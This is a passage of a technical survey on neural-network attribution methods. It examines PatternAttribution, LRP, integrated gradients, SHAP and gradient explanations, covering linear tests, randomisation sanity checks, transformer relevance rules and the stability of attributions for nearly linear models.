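The two-regime pattern ranked first of the four methods by a large margin. The linear pattern ranked last, behind both estimates that fail the linear test, although it is exact for every linear model. Kindermans and colleagues say little about the linear pattern's result. Since the methods that pass the test ranked first and last, knowing which methods are right for linear models would not have helped anyone pick a good one in this experiment.

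The ranking also differs from that of the first experiment, where the linear pattern beat the filter in the unit-by-unit scores. Here it lost to the filter when both were used to explain the whole network. The linear pattern missed much of the signal in the dense layers, and those few bad layers may have spoiled the overall result. Another possible reason is that patterns combine badly across layers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and strange-looking images can lower the network's confidence by themselves.

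PatternAttribution's advantage also depended on which methods it was compared with. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) repeated the patch test with VGG-16 and the same 50,000 images, but compared more methods. PatternAttribution again beat input times gradient, as well as integrated gradients. However, it did about as well as Guided Backprop, which returns the filter on a linear model, and as several methods that average gradients over many inputs.

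They also found a simple function on which PatternAttribution fails. Let $z$ be the signal in the toy example and let the network compute $1 - \max(0, 1 - z)$, which equals $z$ up to $z = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. On this plateau the hidden unit is inactive, so the backward pass stops at that unit and both features get zero, although the output is 1. Integrated gradients credits the first feature, because its path from the baseline crosses the region where the output rises, but it also wrongly credits the second. Their method averages PatternAttribution's backward pass along that path. It avoids both errors and performed best in their patch test.

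### Explanations that ignore the later layers

A more serious problem, which emerged in 2020, concerns the network's last layer. This layer computes the scores for "cat" and "dog", so an explanation of why the network predicted one over the other should depend on it. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had proposed testing this by replacing the network's learned parameters with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the heatmaps change. They reported that Guided Backprop's heatmaps hardly changed.

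Sixt and colleagues applied the check to a much larger set of methods that modify backpropagation. They used VGG-16, ResNet-50 (a deeper network with connections that skip layers) and a small six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. For 200 validation images, they measured how similar the heatmaps were before and after randomisation, using a standard index that equals 1 for identical images. They also compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, without randomising the network.

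PatternAttribution, Guided Backprop, DeConvNet, deep Taylor decomposition and the usual versions of LRP gave almost the same heatmap for both classes, with similarities close to 1. Their maps also changed little when the later layers were randomised, except that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the colours. The other methods, including the gradient, LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT, gave maps for the two classes with similarities of 0.4 to 0.8.

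For some of the rules, Sixt and colleagues could prove why this happens. The $z^+$-rule multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix whose entries are shares of positive contributions, so none of them is negative. Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column shows where the relevance goes if we explain the first output, and the second column shows where it goes if we explain the second. After more layers the columns become

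$$A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.56 \\ 0.28 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^4 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.675 & 0.650 \\ 0.325 & 0.350 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^8 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.667 & 0.666 \\ 0.333 & 0.334 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The explanations of the two outputs are clearly different one layer back but indistinguishable eight layers back. Each new column is a nonnegative combination of the old columns, so it lies between them, and the range of possible directions shrinks at every step.

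Their theorem shows that as we multiply more non-negative matrices together, the product approaches a matrix whose columns all point in the same direction. The matrices must approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns. The later layers can then change only the scale of the heatmap, and software usually removes that scale before displaying the heatmap. Real networks have finitely many layers, but the convergence is fast. In simulations with random non-negative matrices, the columns' directions agreed to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If we change the 0.4 in $A$ to $-0.4$, the columns after four layers are $(0.16, 0.24)$ and $(-0.47, -0.08)$, which point in very different directions.

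The theorem covers the $z^+$-rule and deep Taylor decomposition's other non-negative rules. It doesn't cover PatternAttribution, whose matrices can contain negative entries. Sixt and colleagues say they could not prove convergence for PatternAttribution, so they measured it. At a late layer, they replaced the relevance with each of two random vectors in turn, ran the rest of the backward pass, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two results, which is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine rose to at least 0.99, though more slowly than for the $z^+$-rule. They had only one set of patterns for VGG-16, so other patterns might behave differently.

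Part of the explanation for PatternNet is that the patterns of different units resemble each other even when their filters don't. A pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, and multiplying by the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ pulls any vector towards the direction in which the layer's inputs vary most. In the toy data, the filters $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are at right angles, but their patterns, $(1, 0.75)$ and $(1, 1)$, are only 8 degrees apart.

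The consequence appears even in a linear network, such as one in which two layers that copy their input are followed by a linear layer with two outputs, $y = x_1 - x_2$ and $e = x_2$. The outputs are independent, and their correct patterns are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. PatternNet returns $(1.75, 1.5)$ for the first output and $(3.75, 3.25)$ for the second. Rescaled so that the first entry is 1, these are $(1, 0.86)$ and $(1, 0.87)$, so the two copying layers make the explanations of independent outputs almost identical. This happens because the covariances that correct the explanation of a single layer blur the explanation when they are applied through several layers. PatternAttribution is unaffected by copying layers, because it multiplies each pattern by the filter, which is zero for every feature except the one being copied.

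### Two checks that disagree

The gradient fails the linear test of Kindermans and colleagues but does not have the fault that Sixt and colleagues found. PatternNet and PatternAttribution pass the test but have the fault. Someone who relied on the linear test alone would have discarded the gradient and kept two methods whose explanations of VGG-16 barely differ from one class to another.

These differing results are compatible, because a method can respond to every parameter of a network and still give importance to suppressor variables, and it can find the right pattern for one layer but lose it over sixteen. Still, they show that the argument from linear models to deep networks doesn't account for what happens when layers are combined.

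PatternNet might be defended as a method for showing the signal that a network has detected, which Kindermans and colleagues distinguish from showing how much each part of that signal contributes to the output. Sixt and colleagues themselves note that such a method might even be meant to converge to a single direction, that of the signal. For a photograph of a cat, perhaps a picture of the cat is the right answer whichever output we ask about.

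This defence is insufficient because different outputs should usually have different patterns, as $y$ and $e$ do in the toy data. If a photograph shows a cat next to a dog, the signal for "cat" is not the signal for "dog". The defence also doesn't cover PatternAttribution, which is supposed to show contributions to one chosen output. The defence works best when there is only one thing to find, as in Sixt and colleagues' example of brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features can be enough to predict the disease.

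The randomisation check has critics too. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, noticed that the check ranks methods almost in the opposite order to tests that cover parts of the image. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did badly on the randomisation check, but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients in a test that replaced patches of the image with a blurred copy and tracked the network's output.

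They give two reasons for distrusting the check. First, the similarity index is lowest, on average, for unrelated maps, so a method that returned random noise would get an excellent score. Gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass. Second, randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can make the grass matter, so a good explanation should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry so much information past a randomised layer that the class scores remain correlated with the original ones.

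These are good reasons not to rank methods by the check, but they don't answer Sixt and colleagues' criticisms. The cosine measurements involve neither random parameters nor the similarity index. The second objection also doesn't apply when only the class changes and the network stays the same.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, traced the problem to the choice of root point. They proved that if each layer's root points stay fixed when its input changes slightly, the decomposition reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. Decomposing the network layer by layer then adds nothing to the gradient. If the root points change with the input, as they do in PatternAttribution and under the $z^+$-rule, the theory allows any explanation, because a suitable choice of root points can produce it.

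The theory also requires each root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, since Taylor's theorem can't usefully be applied to a ReLU network beyond that region. Sixt and Landgraf computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small random network with three layers. Under every rule they tried, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay outside its region.

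They also showed how a heatmap can look right for the wrong reason. They trained a network to answer questions about pictures of coloured shapes with 93% accuracy. The $z^+$-rule highlighted the object the question was about, as an earlier benchmark had found. But when they used the rule to explain a wrong answer to the same question, the map hardly changed. The network combines the question with the image at an early stage, so the map could reflect the question but not the answer.

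### Layer-wise rules for transformers

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest because they used image classifiers from 2014 and 2015. Most current language models, and many image models, are transformers. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or image patches). Its attention layers update each token with a weighted average of vectors, called values, computed from the other tokens. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, and the layer multiplies them together. The rules for linear layers don't specify how to divide the credit between them.

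One solution, called CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. The layer is then linear in the values, so LRP's basic rule applies, but the explanation leaves out why the network weighted some tokens more than others. Another solution, AttnLRP, uses deep Taylor decomposition to derive a rule that gives half of the relevance to each factor of a product.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares LRP with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion. It starts from linear networks, where the two methods agree. This is also a linear test, but its correct answer is $w_jx_j$, which Kindermans and colleagues rejected.

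The methods stop agreeing when a network multiplies features together. For the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, AttnLRP's rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and splits the other 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are $(6, 6, 12)$. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are $(12, 6, 6)$. Both networks compute the same function, so at least one of the explanations is wrong. Leave-one-out gives each feature 24 in both cases, but these scores add up to 72 rather than 24.

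You et al. found the same fault in small trained networks with attention but no softmax, the step that normally turns attention scores into weights. Two networks had identical outputs and differed only in the order of their matrix multiplications, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was 0.79. For both networks, the correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out scores was close to zero.

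In BERT, a language model from 2018, CP-LRP's scores for single sentences from film reviews had an average correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews, the correlations were almost the same (0.26 and 0.25). When You and colleagues removed many words from the sentences in order of score, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant words slightly better than CP-LRP. Leave-one-out is therefore a debatable standard here, but the problem with the order of multiplication doesn't depend on it.

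In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier LRP rules for transformers ignored positional encoding, the part of the input that represents each token's position. These rules therefore lost the relevance that should have gone to the positions, and the scores no longer added up to the output. The paper fixes this by treating each input as a pair of a token and a position.

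Researchers use these rules for more than heatmaps. *RelP* (2025) holds attention weights constant to find the parts of a language model that perform a given task. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens while a model is running, and still derives them from deep Taylor decomposition. A rule that misplaces relevance could now affect a model's behavior as well as people's beliefs about it.

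The fault that Sixt and colleagues described also persists. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested a version of LRP on ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, with attention held constant. After the whole network was randomised, the method's maps still had a rank correlation of about 0.45 with those of the trained network, the highest of any method compared. Yet the routes by which relevance travels back through the layers changed as much as they would between two entirely random networks. The method responds to the parameters of the later layers, but much of that response disappears when it sums all the routes that end at the same pixel.

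## Whether explanations carry over to nearly linear models

Hardly any network in use is exactly linear, so the linear test would be more useful if its results also held for almost linear models. Kindermans and colleagues' phrase "limit of simplicity" suggests that they do. If a model's output never differs from a linear function by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, some methods must give the model an explanation close to the linear function's, but others need not.

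### A line with a ripple

Take a model with one feature,

$$f(x) = wx + 0.001\sin(10000x),$$

and let $w = 3$. The output never differs from $3x$ by more than 0.001, so on a graph the two look identical. But the derivative is $3 + 10\cos(10000x)$, which varies between $-7$ and 13 and goes from one extreme to the other when $x$ changes by 0.0003.

At $x = 2$ the output is 6.0006 and the gradient is 11.1. Input times gradient gives the feature a score of 22.3, compared with 6 for the linear model. Occlusion with a zero baseline gives $f(2) - f(0) = 6.0006$. Integrated gradients gives the same score, because with a single feature the integral of the slope is the total change in output.

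*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* helps to explain the difference by showing that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a simpler function around the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. The gradient's neighbourhood is infinitely small, so even the finest ripple is wide by comparison. SmoothGrad uses a wider neighbourhood because it averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging multiplies the ripple's contribution to the gradient by $e^{-(10000\sigma)^2/2}$. This factor is 0.61 for $\sigma = 0.0001$ and practically zero for $\sigma = 0.001$.

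The gradient still correctly describes how the output responds to a tiny change in $x$, but its value is now 11.1, far from 3. When $x$ rises by 1, the output rises by 3, give or take 0.002. These two quantities are equal for an exactly linear model, so the linear test can't show which of them a method measures.

### Methods that compare outputs

Marginal SHAP can't be misled by a small ripple, and the proof is short. Write the model as $f = g + h$, where $g$ is linear and $h$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ everywhere. For a set $S$ of known features, let $v_f(S)$ be the average output when those features keep their values and the others vary as they do in the data. Averaging $h$ can't take it outside its range, so

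$$|v_f(S) - v_g(S)| \le \varepsilon.$$

The Shapley value of feature $j$ is a weighted average of the differences $v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)$, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Replacing $g$ with $f$ changes each difference, and therefore the Shapley value, by at most $2\varepsilon$, which is 0.002 for the ripple.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves this kind of bound for a family of methods that remove features, including occlusion. With $d$ features, the two models' score vectors are at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$ apart. The proof does not assume that $g$ is linear, so any two models with similar outputs get similar scores.

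Taimeskhanov and Garreau use a theorem from functional analysis to show what such methods have in common. Suppose the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, and the scores converge whenever the model's outputs converge everywhere at the same rate. Then each score is a weighted sum (in general an integral) of the model's outputs, with weights that don't depend on the model. Changing each output by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the total absolute weight. Occlusion has weights of $1$ and $-1$, so its total is 2. A slope measured over a step of length $s$ has weights of $1/s$ and $-1/s$, so its total is $2/s$, which grows without bound as the step shrinks. The gradient is the limit of these slopes as $s$ goes to zero, so no such bound applies to it.

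LIME for tables also compares averages. It divides each feature's range into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg derived the limit of its coefficients as the number of samples grows. When LIME weights all its samples equally, their formula reduces to the average output for samples in the same bin as the input minus the average for all other samples. The ripple can change this difference by at most 0.002. The pattern of a whole model is stable too, because the covariance between a feature and the output changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the feature's standard deviation.

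When an explanation method is stable, its faults on linear models carry over to nearly linear ones, as do its successes. In the blood pressure example, marginal SHAP gives the patient's age a score of $-0.71$. For any network whose output stays within 0.001 of that classifier's, the score is within 0.002 of $-0.71$. If this score is a mistake, then the mistake is not limited to exactly linear models.

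The bound for marginal SHAP requires the two models to be close everywhere, including at inputs that never occur. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and each averages zero. The models $x_1$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ then agree on every real input, but at $(1, 1)$ marginal SHAP gives $(1, 0)$ for the first and $(3, -2)$ for the second. Conditional SHAP gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both. Lin and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP needs the models to be close only on inputs that can occur.

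Even conditional SHAP can give different explanations for two models that differ only on rare inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) starts from the model $x_1$ and adds a constant $C$ to its output only when $x_2$ has one particular, very unlikely value. For an input with that value, conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of $C$ instead of zero. This seems right, since the output for that input has changed by $C$, but it means a small average error on test data doesn't guarantee similar explanations.

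### Integrated gradients can move far

Integrated gradients was safe from the ripple with one feature, but it isn't with two. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.001\sin\big(10000(x_1 - x_2)\big),$$

with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The two features are equal at every point of the straight path between them, so the sine's argument is always zero and its cosine is always 1. The ripple therefore adds 10 to the first partial derivative and $-10$ to the second all the way along the path. The attributions are $(13, -12)$, compared with $(3, -2)$ for the linear model. They still sum to 1, which is the correct total, so checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem. Occlusion gives $(2.9997, -1.9997)$.

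This failure depends on the path running exactly along the ripple's crests and troughs. If we move the input to $(1, 1.01)$, the path crosses the ripple often enough for most of its effect to cancel, and the attributions are $(2.95, -1.97)$. However, equal features are common in images. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of clear sky often have the same value, and they remain equal along the whole path from a black baseline.

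A similar example needs only two ReLUs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the function $|x_1 - x_2|$, which equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are $(-1, 1.001)$ at $(1, 1.001)$ and $(1, -0.999)$ at $(1, 0.999)$. The output is 0.001 at both points, and the function never exceeds that value along either path from the baseline.

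Integrated gradients attributions carry over between two models when the models' slopes are close. If the slopes differ by at most $\gamma$ along the path, the attribution to feature $j$ differs by at most $\gamma$ times the distance between the feature's input and baseline values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) uses the same idea when it replaces a network with smoother and smoother approximations. It proves that the approximations' attributions converge to the network's when the approximations' gradients stay bounded and converge to the network's along almost all of the path.

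These examples also show that Taimeskhanov and Garreau's curvature bound doesn't cover integrated gradients, because the method violates their assumption that a small change in the outputs changes the attributions only a little. Yet they present the bound as a generalisation of what others had observed for integrated gradients and similar methods.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues judge an explanation by what its recipient can learn about the model. The recipient at first knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions, such as all linear functions or all decision trees. They then see the model's output for one input $x_0$, followed by the explanation. The output rules out every function in the class with a different output at $x_0$, and the explanation rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. They call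 the explanation informative if the functions that are left form a less complex class than before.

They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random noise. Draw $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the data, and give each a label $\sigma_i$ of $1$ or $-1$ by tossing a coin. Then find the function in the class $\mathcal{F}$ that agrees best with the labels. The Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over many such draws:

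$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = E\left[\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\sigma_1 f(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n f(x_n)}{n}\right].$$

If the outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, a class that can fit any labels has complexity 1. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because that function agrees with random labels as often as it disagrees.

For example, take the lines $wx$ with $w$ between $-1$ and 1, inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and $x_0 = 0$. Every line has output 0 at $x_0$, so knowing the output doesn't rule out any of them. With $n = 1$, the line that best fits a random label has an agreement of $|x|$, so the complexity is the average of $|x|$, which is 0.5. The gradient is $w$, so knowing it as well leaves a single line and a complexity of 0.

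Now let the class contain every differentiable function that stays within 0.001 of such a line. The complexity before the explanation is 0.501. Suppose the output at $x_0$ is 0 and the gradient there is 0.3. These values no longer rule out any line, because a function can follow the line with slope $-1$ and have a tiny ripple at $x_0$ that gives it a gradient of 0.3. The complexity after the explanation is still 0.501.

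Günther and colleagues prove the same for linear functions of any number of features. The gradient is informative if the model is exactly linear, but not if the class includes all differentiable functions within $\varepsilon$ of a linear one, however small $\varepsilon$ is. To prove this, they take a function that fits the random labels well and change it only inside a ball around $x_0$ small enough to contain none of the $n$ inputs. The changed function equals the real model inside the ball, so it has the right gradient at $x_0$ and still fits the labels as well as before.

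The same proof works for the class of all differentiable functions. The gradient isn't informative for the class of all polynomials either, even though polynomials are smooth. Limiting only how steep the functions can be doesn't make the gradient informative, because the slope can still change abruptly. The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. Polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients satisfy both conditions.

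This positive result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition counts any reduction in complexity, however small. The ripple's slope is never steeper than 13 and its curvature never exceeds $0.001 \cdot 10000^2 = 100{,}000$, so it belongs to a class for which the gradient is informative. Yet its gradient is useless as a guide to the function more than about 0.0001 away. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that the next step is to measure how much information an explanation gives, and that they can't yet say how much curvature is too much.

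For nearly linear functions, we can answer part of this question with a classical inequality. Let $h$ be the deviation from the line, with $|h| \le \varepsilon$ and curvature at most $\beta$. The average slope of $h$ between $x - s$ and $x + s$ is at most $\varepsilon/s$, and the slope at $x$ differs from this average by at most $\beta s/2$. Choosing $s = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\beta}$ gives

$$|h'(x)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{s} + \frac{\beta s}{2} = \sqrt{2\varepsilon\beta}.$$

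With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a curvature limit of 1, the gradient is within 0.045 of the linear model's weight. With a limit of 100,000, the bound is 14, which is too loose to be useful. So the gradient of a nearly linear model is close to the linear model's weight if the curvature is small compared with $1/\varepsilon$.

### SHAP and certified explanations

For nearly linear functions, SHAP does better than the gradient, as one might expect because it uses outputs from all over the input space. If each feature of the input is 1 above its average, marginal SHAP gives every weight of the underlying linear function to within 0.002.

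Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP isn't informative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether $x_1$ exceeds 0.3, and gives a fixed output for each combination of results. The SHAP scores at $x_0$ depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A deep enough tree can therefore fit any labels inside tiny boxes around the sampled inputs, while its output elsewhere keeps the average, and so the scores, unchanged.

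The result also holds for sums of trees that each use one feature. For these models, SHAP returns exactly what each feature's tree contributes relative to its average. The explanation is correct by the usual standard, but the recipient learns nothing from it about how the model behaves at other inputs. If the trees' depth is limited, SHAP becomes informative when measured on a large enough sample.

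Instead of restricting the model, one can add information to the explanation. Günther and colleagues consider a gradient with a guarantee that, within a distance $r$ of the input, the gradients at any two points differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. For all differentiable functions with limited steepness, a gradient is informative with this guarantee but not without it. A counterfactual explanation is also informative if it is the nearest input with a different classification, because it then guarantees that every closer input has the same classification as $x_0$. But the software people use only searches for some nearby input with a different classification, so it can't guarantee this.

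### ReLU networks up close

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region, so everything known about linear models applies there. How useful this is depends on how far the region around an input extends.

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show how to compute the distance from an input to the nearest edge. If $z_i(x)$ is the value that unit $i$ passes to its ReLU, the distance is

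$$r = \min_i \frac{|z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla z_i(x)\|}.$$

For a single unit with weights $(3, -2)$ at the input $(2, 1)$, the gradient is constant within a distance of $4/\sqrt{13} \approx 1.11$. Günther and colleagues ask for this kind of guarantee. Lee et al. also train networks to have larger regions around the training data, because they consider the gradients of ordinary deep networks inherently unstable.

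The regions can be extremely small even in a small network. On inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLUs can compute the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it 13 times, once per layer, gives a zigzag with $2^{13} = 8192$ straight pieces. With a third ReLU in each layer to carry $x$ forward, the network can add a scaled-down zigzag to the line $3x$. If the zigzag's slopes are $10$ and $-10$, its height is $10/8192 \approx 0.0012$. A network of 39 ReLUs can therefore stay within 0.001 of the line $3x + 0.0006$ while its gradient alternates between $13$ and $-7$.

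But the gradient can be stable even when the region is small. A network that approximates a gentle curve may have thousands of regions, with weights that barely differ between neighboring ones. The distance $r$ is therefore a cautious measure, because the gradient is constant up to that distance but may stay nearly the same much further out.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The negative results may not apply to trained networks, since nobody trains a network to compute a zigzag. The results concern classes that contain every differentiable function or every tree, and training may produce only a small, well-behaved part of such a class.

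*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) provides some evidence for this. It reports that networks with close to the maximum number of regions usually occupy only a small part of parameter space. For random parameters that meet certain conditions, the expected number of regions is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. For the network with 39 ReLUs and one input, that means at most about 39 regions on average, instead of 8192. The bound is much less reassuring for a photograph, because the exponent is the number of pixel values.

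Training can also simplify a network near the data. Patel and Montúfar replicated an earlier finding that the number of linear regions near the data falls sharply late in training, as the network becomes more robust to small adversarial changes in its input. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) found relatively few regions in small balls around data points. Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can be accurate and have low curvature.

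Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) found that the linear regions of normally trained networks were too small for a meaningful robustness guarantee, at least in simple networks with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) suggests that fitting complex data requires many relatively small regions. The edges of these regions also tend to be closer in larger networks. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives bounds under which the average distance to the nearest edge shrinks in proportion to the number of units. More directly, Lin and colleagues cite a study in which minor changes to an image substantially altered its heatmap but not the prediction.

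Having fewer linear regions near the data doesn't always make a network's gradient more useful. Networks that lose regions late in training tend towards nearly piecewise constant functions. Their gradient is stable because it is close to zero around each training example, so it gives little information about what distinguishes that example from one in another class.

Gradient explanations may also mislead in networks that nobody has tampered with. Training pushes a network toward correct outputs on the data but puts little direct constraint on its slope in directions in which the data don't vary. In the example with two equal features, $x_1$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ fit the data equally well, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(3, -2)$. A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom. Lin and colleagues cite researchers who altered networks to produce whatever gradient explanations they wanted,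 and others who hid a model's reliance on sensitive features from LIME and SHAP.

Smoothing the explanation avoids assuming that the network is well behaved, but the result describes a smoothed version of the network. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (2025) calls this distortion an "explanation gap" and measures it for several methods. For the ripple, the gap is harmless if we want to know what happens when $x$ rises by 1, but it matters if we want to know why two almost identical inputs received different outputs, because smoothing may remove the fine detail that caused the difference.

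Given this objection, the negative results don't prove that gradients never explain trained networks. But the objection doesn't show that a particular network's gradient is informative, because that depends on how the network behaves around the input. Someone with access to the weights can check this by computing $r$ or by comparing gradients at many nearby points, although a finite sample can miss a narrow ripple. An outside auditor who receives only the heatmap can't make either check and has to rely on the developer's guarantee.

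## Nonlinear functions about which the linear test says little

If two explanation methods agree on every linear model but disagree about a nonlinear function, the linear test gives no reason to prefer either. Many popular methods are in this position. With a baseline of zero, input times gradient, LRP's basic rule, occlusion, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on linear models, but some of them disagree as soon as the function has a single bend. (In this section the baseline is zero unless stated otherwise, and a feature missing from a Shapley calculation takes its baseline value.)

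Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, explain where the room for disagreement comes from. They write the scores of fourteen methods as weighted sums of independent effects, which a feature has whatever the other features do, and interaction effects, which need several features at once. In their example, a network recognises a study room by computing

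$$3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}},$$

where each variable is 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if not. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect of 3 and a third of the interaction effect, or 3.67 in total. Occlusion gives it the whole interaction effect, for a score of 5. A linear model has no interaction effects, so the linear test can't check how a method divides them.

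Deng and colleagues think a faithful method should assign each feature's independent effect entirely to that feature, and divide each interaction effect completely among the features involved. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both do this, but they can divide the same interaction differently. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, integrated gradients gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ and the Shapley value gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that, under a continuity condition, a gradient-based method's attributions for monomials (products of powers, like $x_1^2x_2$) determine its attributions for every function that equals its Taylor series. The linear test covers only the monomials $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on.

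### Saturation

Let $f(x) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$. The output rises with the sum of the features until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the input $(1, 1)$, the sum is 2 and the output is 1.

The gradient is $(0, 0)$, because a small change to either feature leaves the sum above 1. Occlusion also gives $(0, 0)$, because either feature alone gives an output of 1. Along the integrated gradients path, the sum is $2t$, so each partial derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, and each feature gets 0.5. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing.

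In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small ReLU network that computes this function to argue for their method, DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT also assigns 0.5 to each input. They point out that Guided Backprop and DeConvNet fail on this function, as do the gradient and occlusion.

The zeros are correct in a narrow sense, since neither nudging nor removing a single feature changes the output. But a model that ignores its input and always outputs 1 gets the same zeros. Suppose, for example, that a DNA sequence contains two copies of a short motif, either of which is enough to switch on a gene. A biologist who mutates the sequence one position at a time will see no change in the model's prediction and may conclude that neither copy matters.

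Averaging gradients over a path doesn't remove every difficulty of this kind. Take $f(x) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(3, 2)$, where the output is 2. On the straight path from zero, $x_2$ is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients returns $(0, 2)$. If $x_1$ falls from 3 to 1.9, all the credit moves to $x_1$ and the attributions become $(1.9, 0)$. The Shapley value at $(3, 2)$ is $(1, 1)$, because the output stays at 0 until both features are present.

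DeepLIFT's simpler rule also returns $(0, 2)$. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since both inputs are relevant to a minimum, and they designed a second rule that splits the total equally between the inputs. But $(0, 2)$ is more useful to someone who wants to increase the output, because raising $x_2$ increases it and raising $x_1$ has no effect. All these methods agree on linear models, where changing a feature that contributes to the output also changes the output.

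### Products

Let $f(x) = x_1x_2$ at $(1, 1)$. The derivative with respect to each feature is the value of the other, so input times gradient returns $(1, 1)$. These scores add up to 2, although the output is 1. By Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, if multiplying every input by $c > 0$ multiplies the output by $c^k$, the scores from input times gradient add up to $k$ times the output. Linear models and ReLU networks of any depth have $k = 1$ when they have no biases, so their scores add up to the output and testing on them does not reveal the error.

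Integrated gradients and the Shapley value return $(0.5, 0.5)$, which adds up correctly. They return the same numbers for the saturating function and for a plain average:

| Function at $(1, 1)$ | Output | Input times gradient, occlusion | Integrated gradients, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | 1 | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 1 | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
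| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | $(1, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

Removing one feature leaves the output of the first function at 1, halves the output of the second, and reduces the output of the third to 0. If the features are two symptoms and the output is a diagnosis, a doctor who doubts one of the symptoms needs to know which of these functions the model computes, and the scores $(0.5, 0.5)$ don't help. Occlusion distinguishes the functions because its scores add up to less than the output when the features can replace each other, and to more than the output when both are required. A method whose scores must add up to the output can't show this difference.

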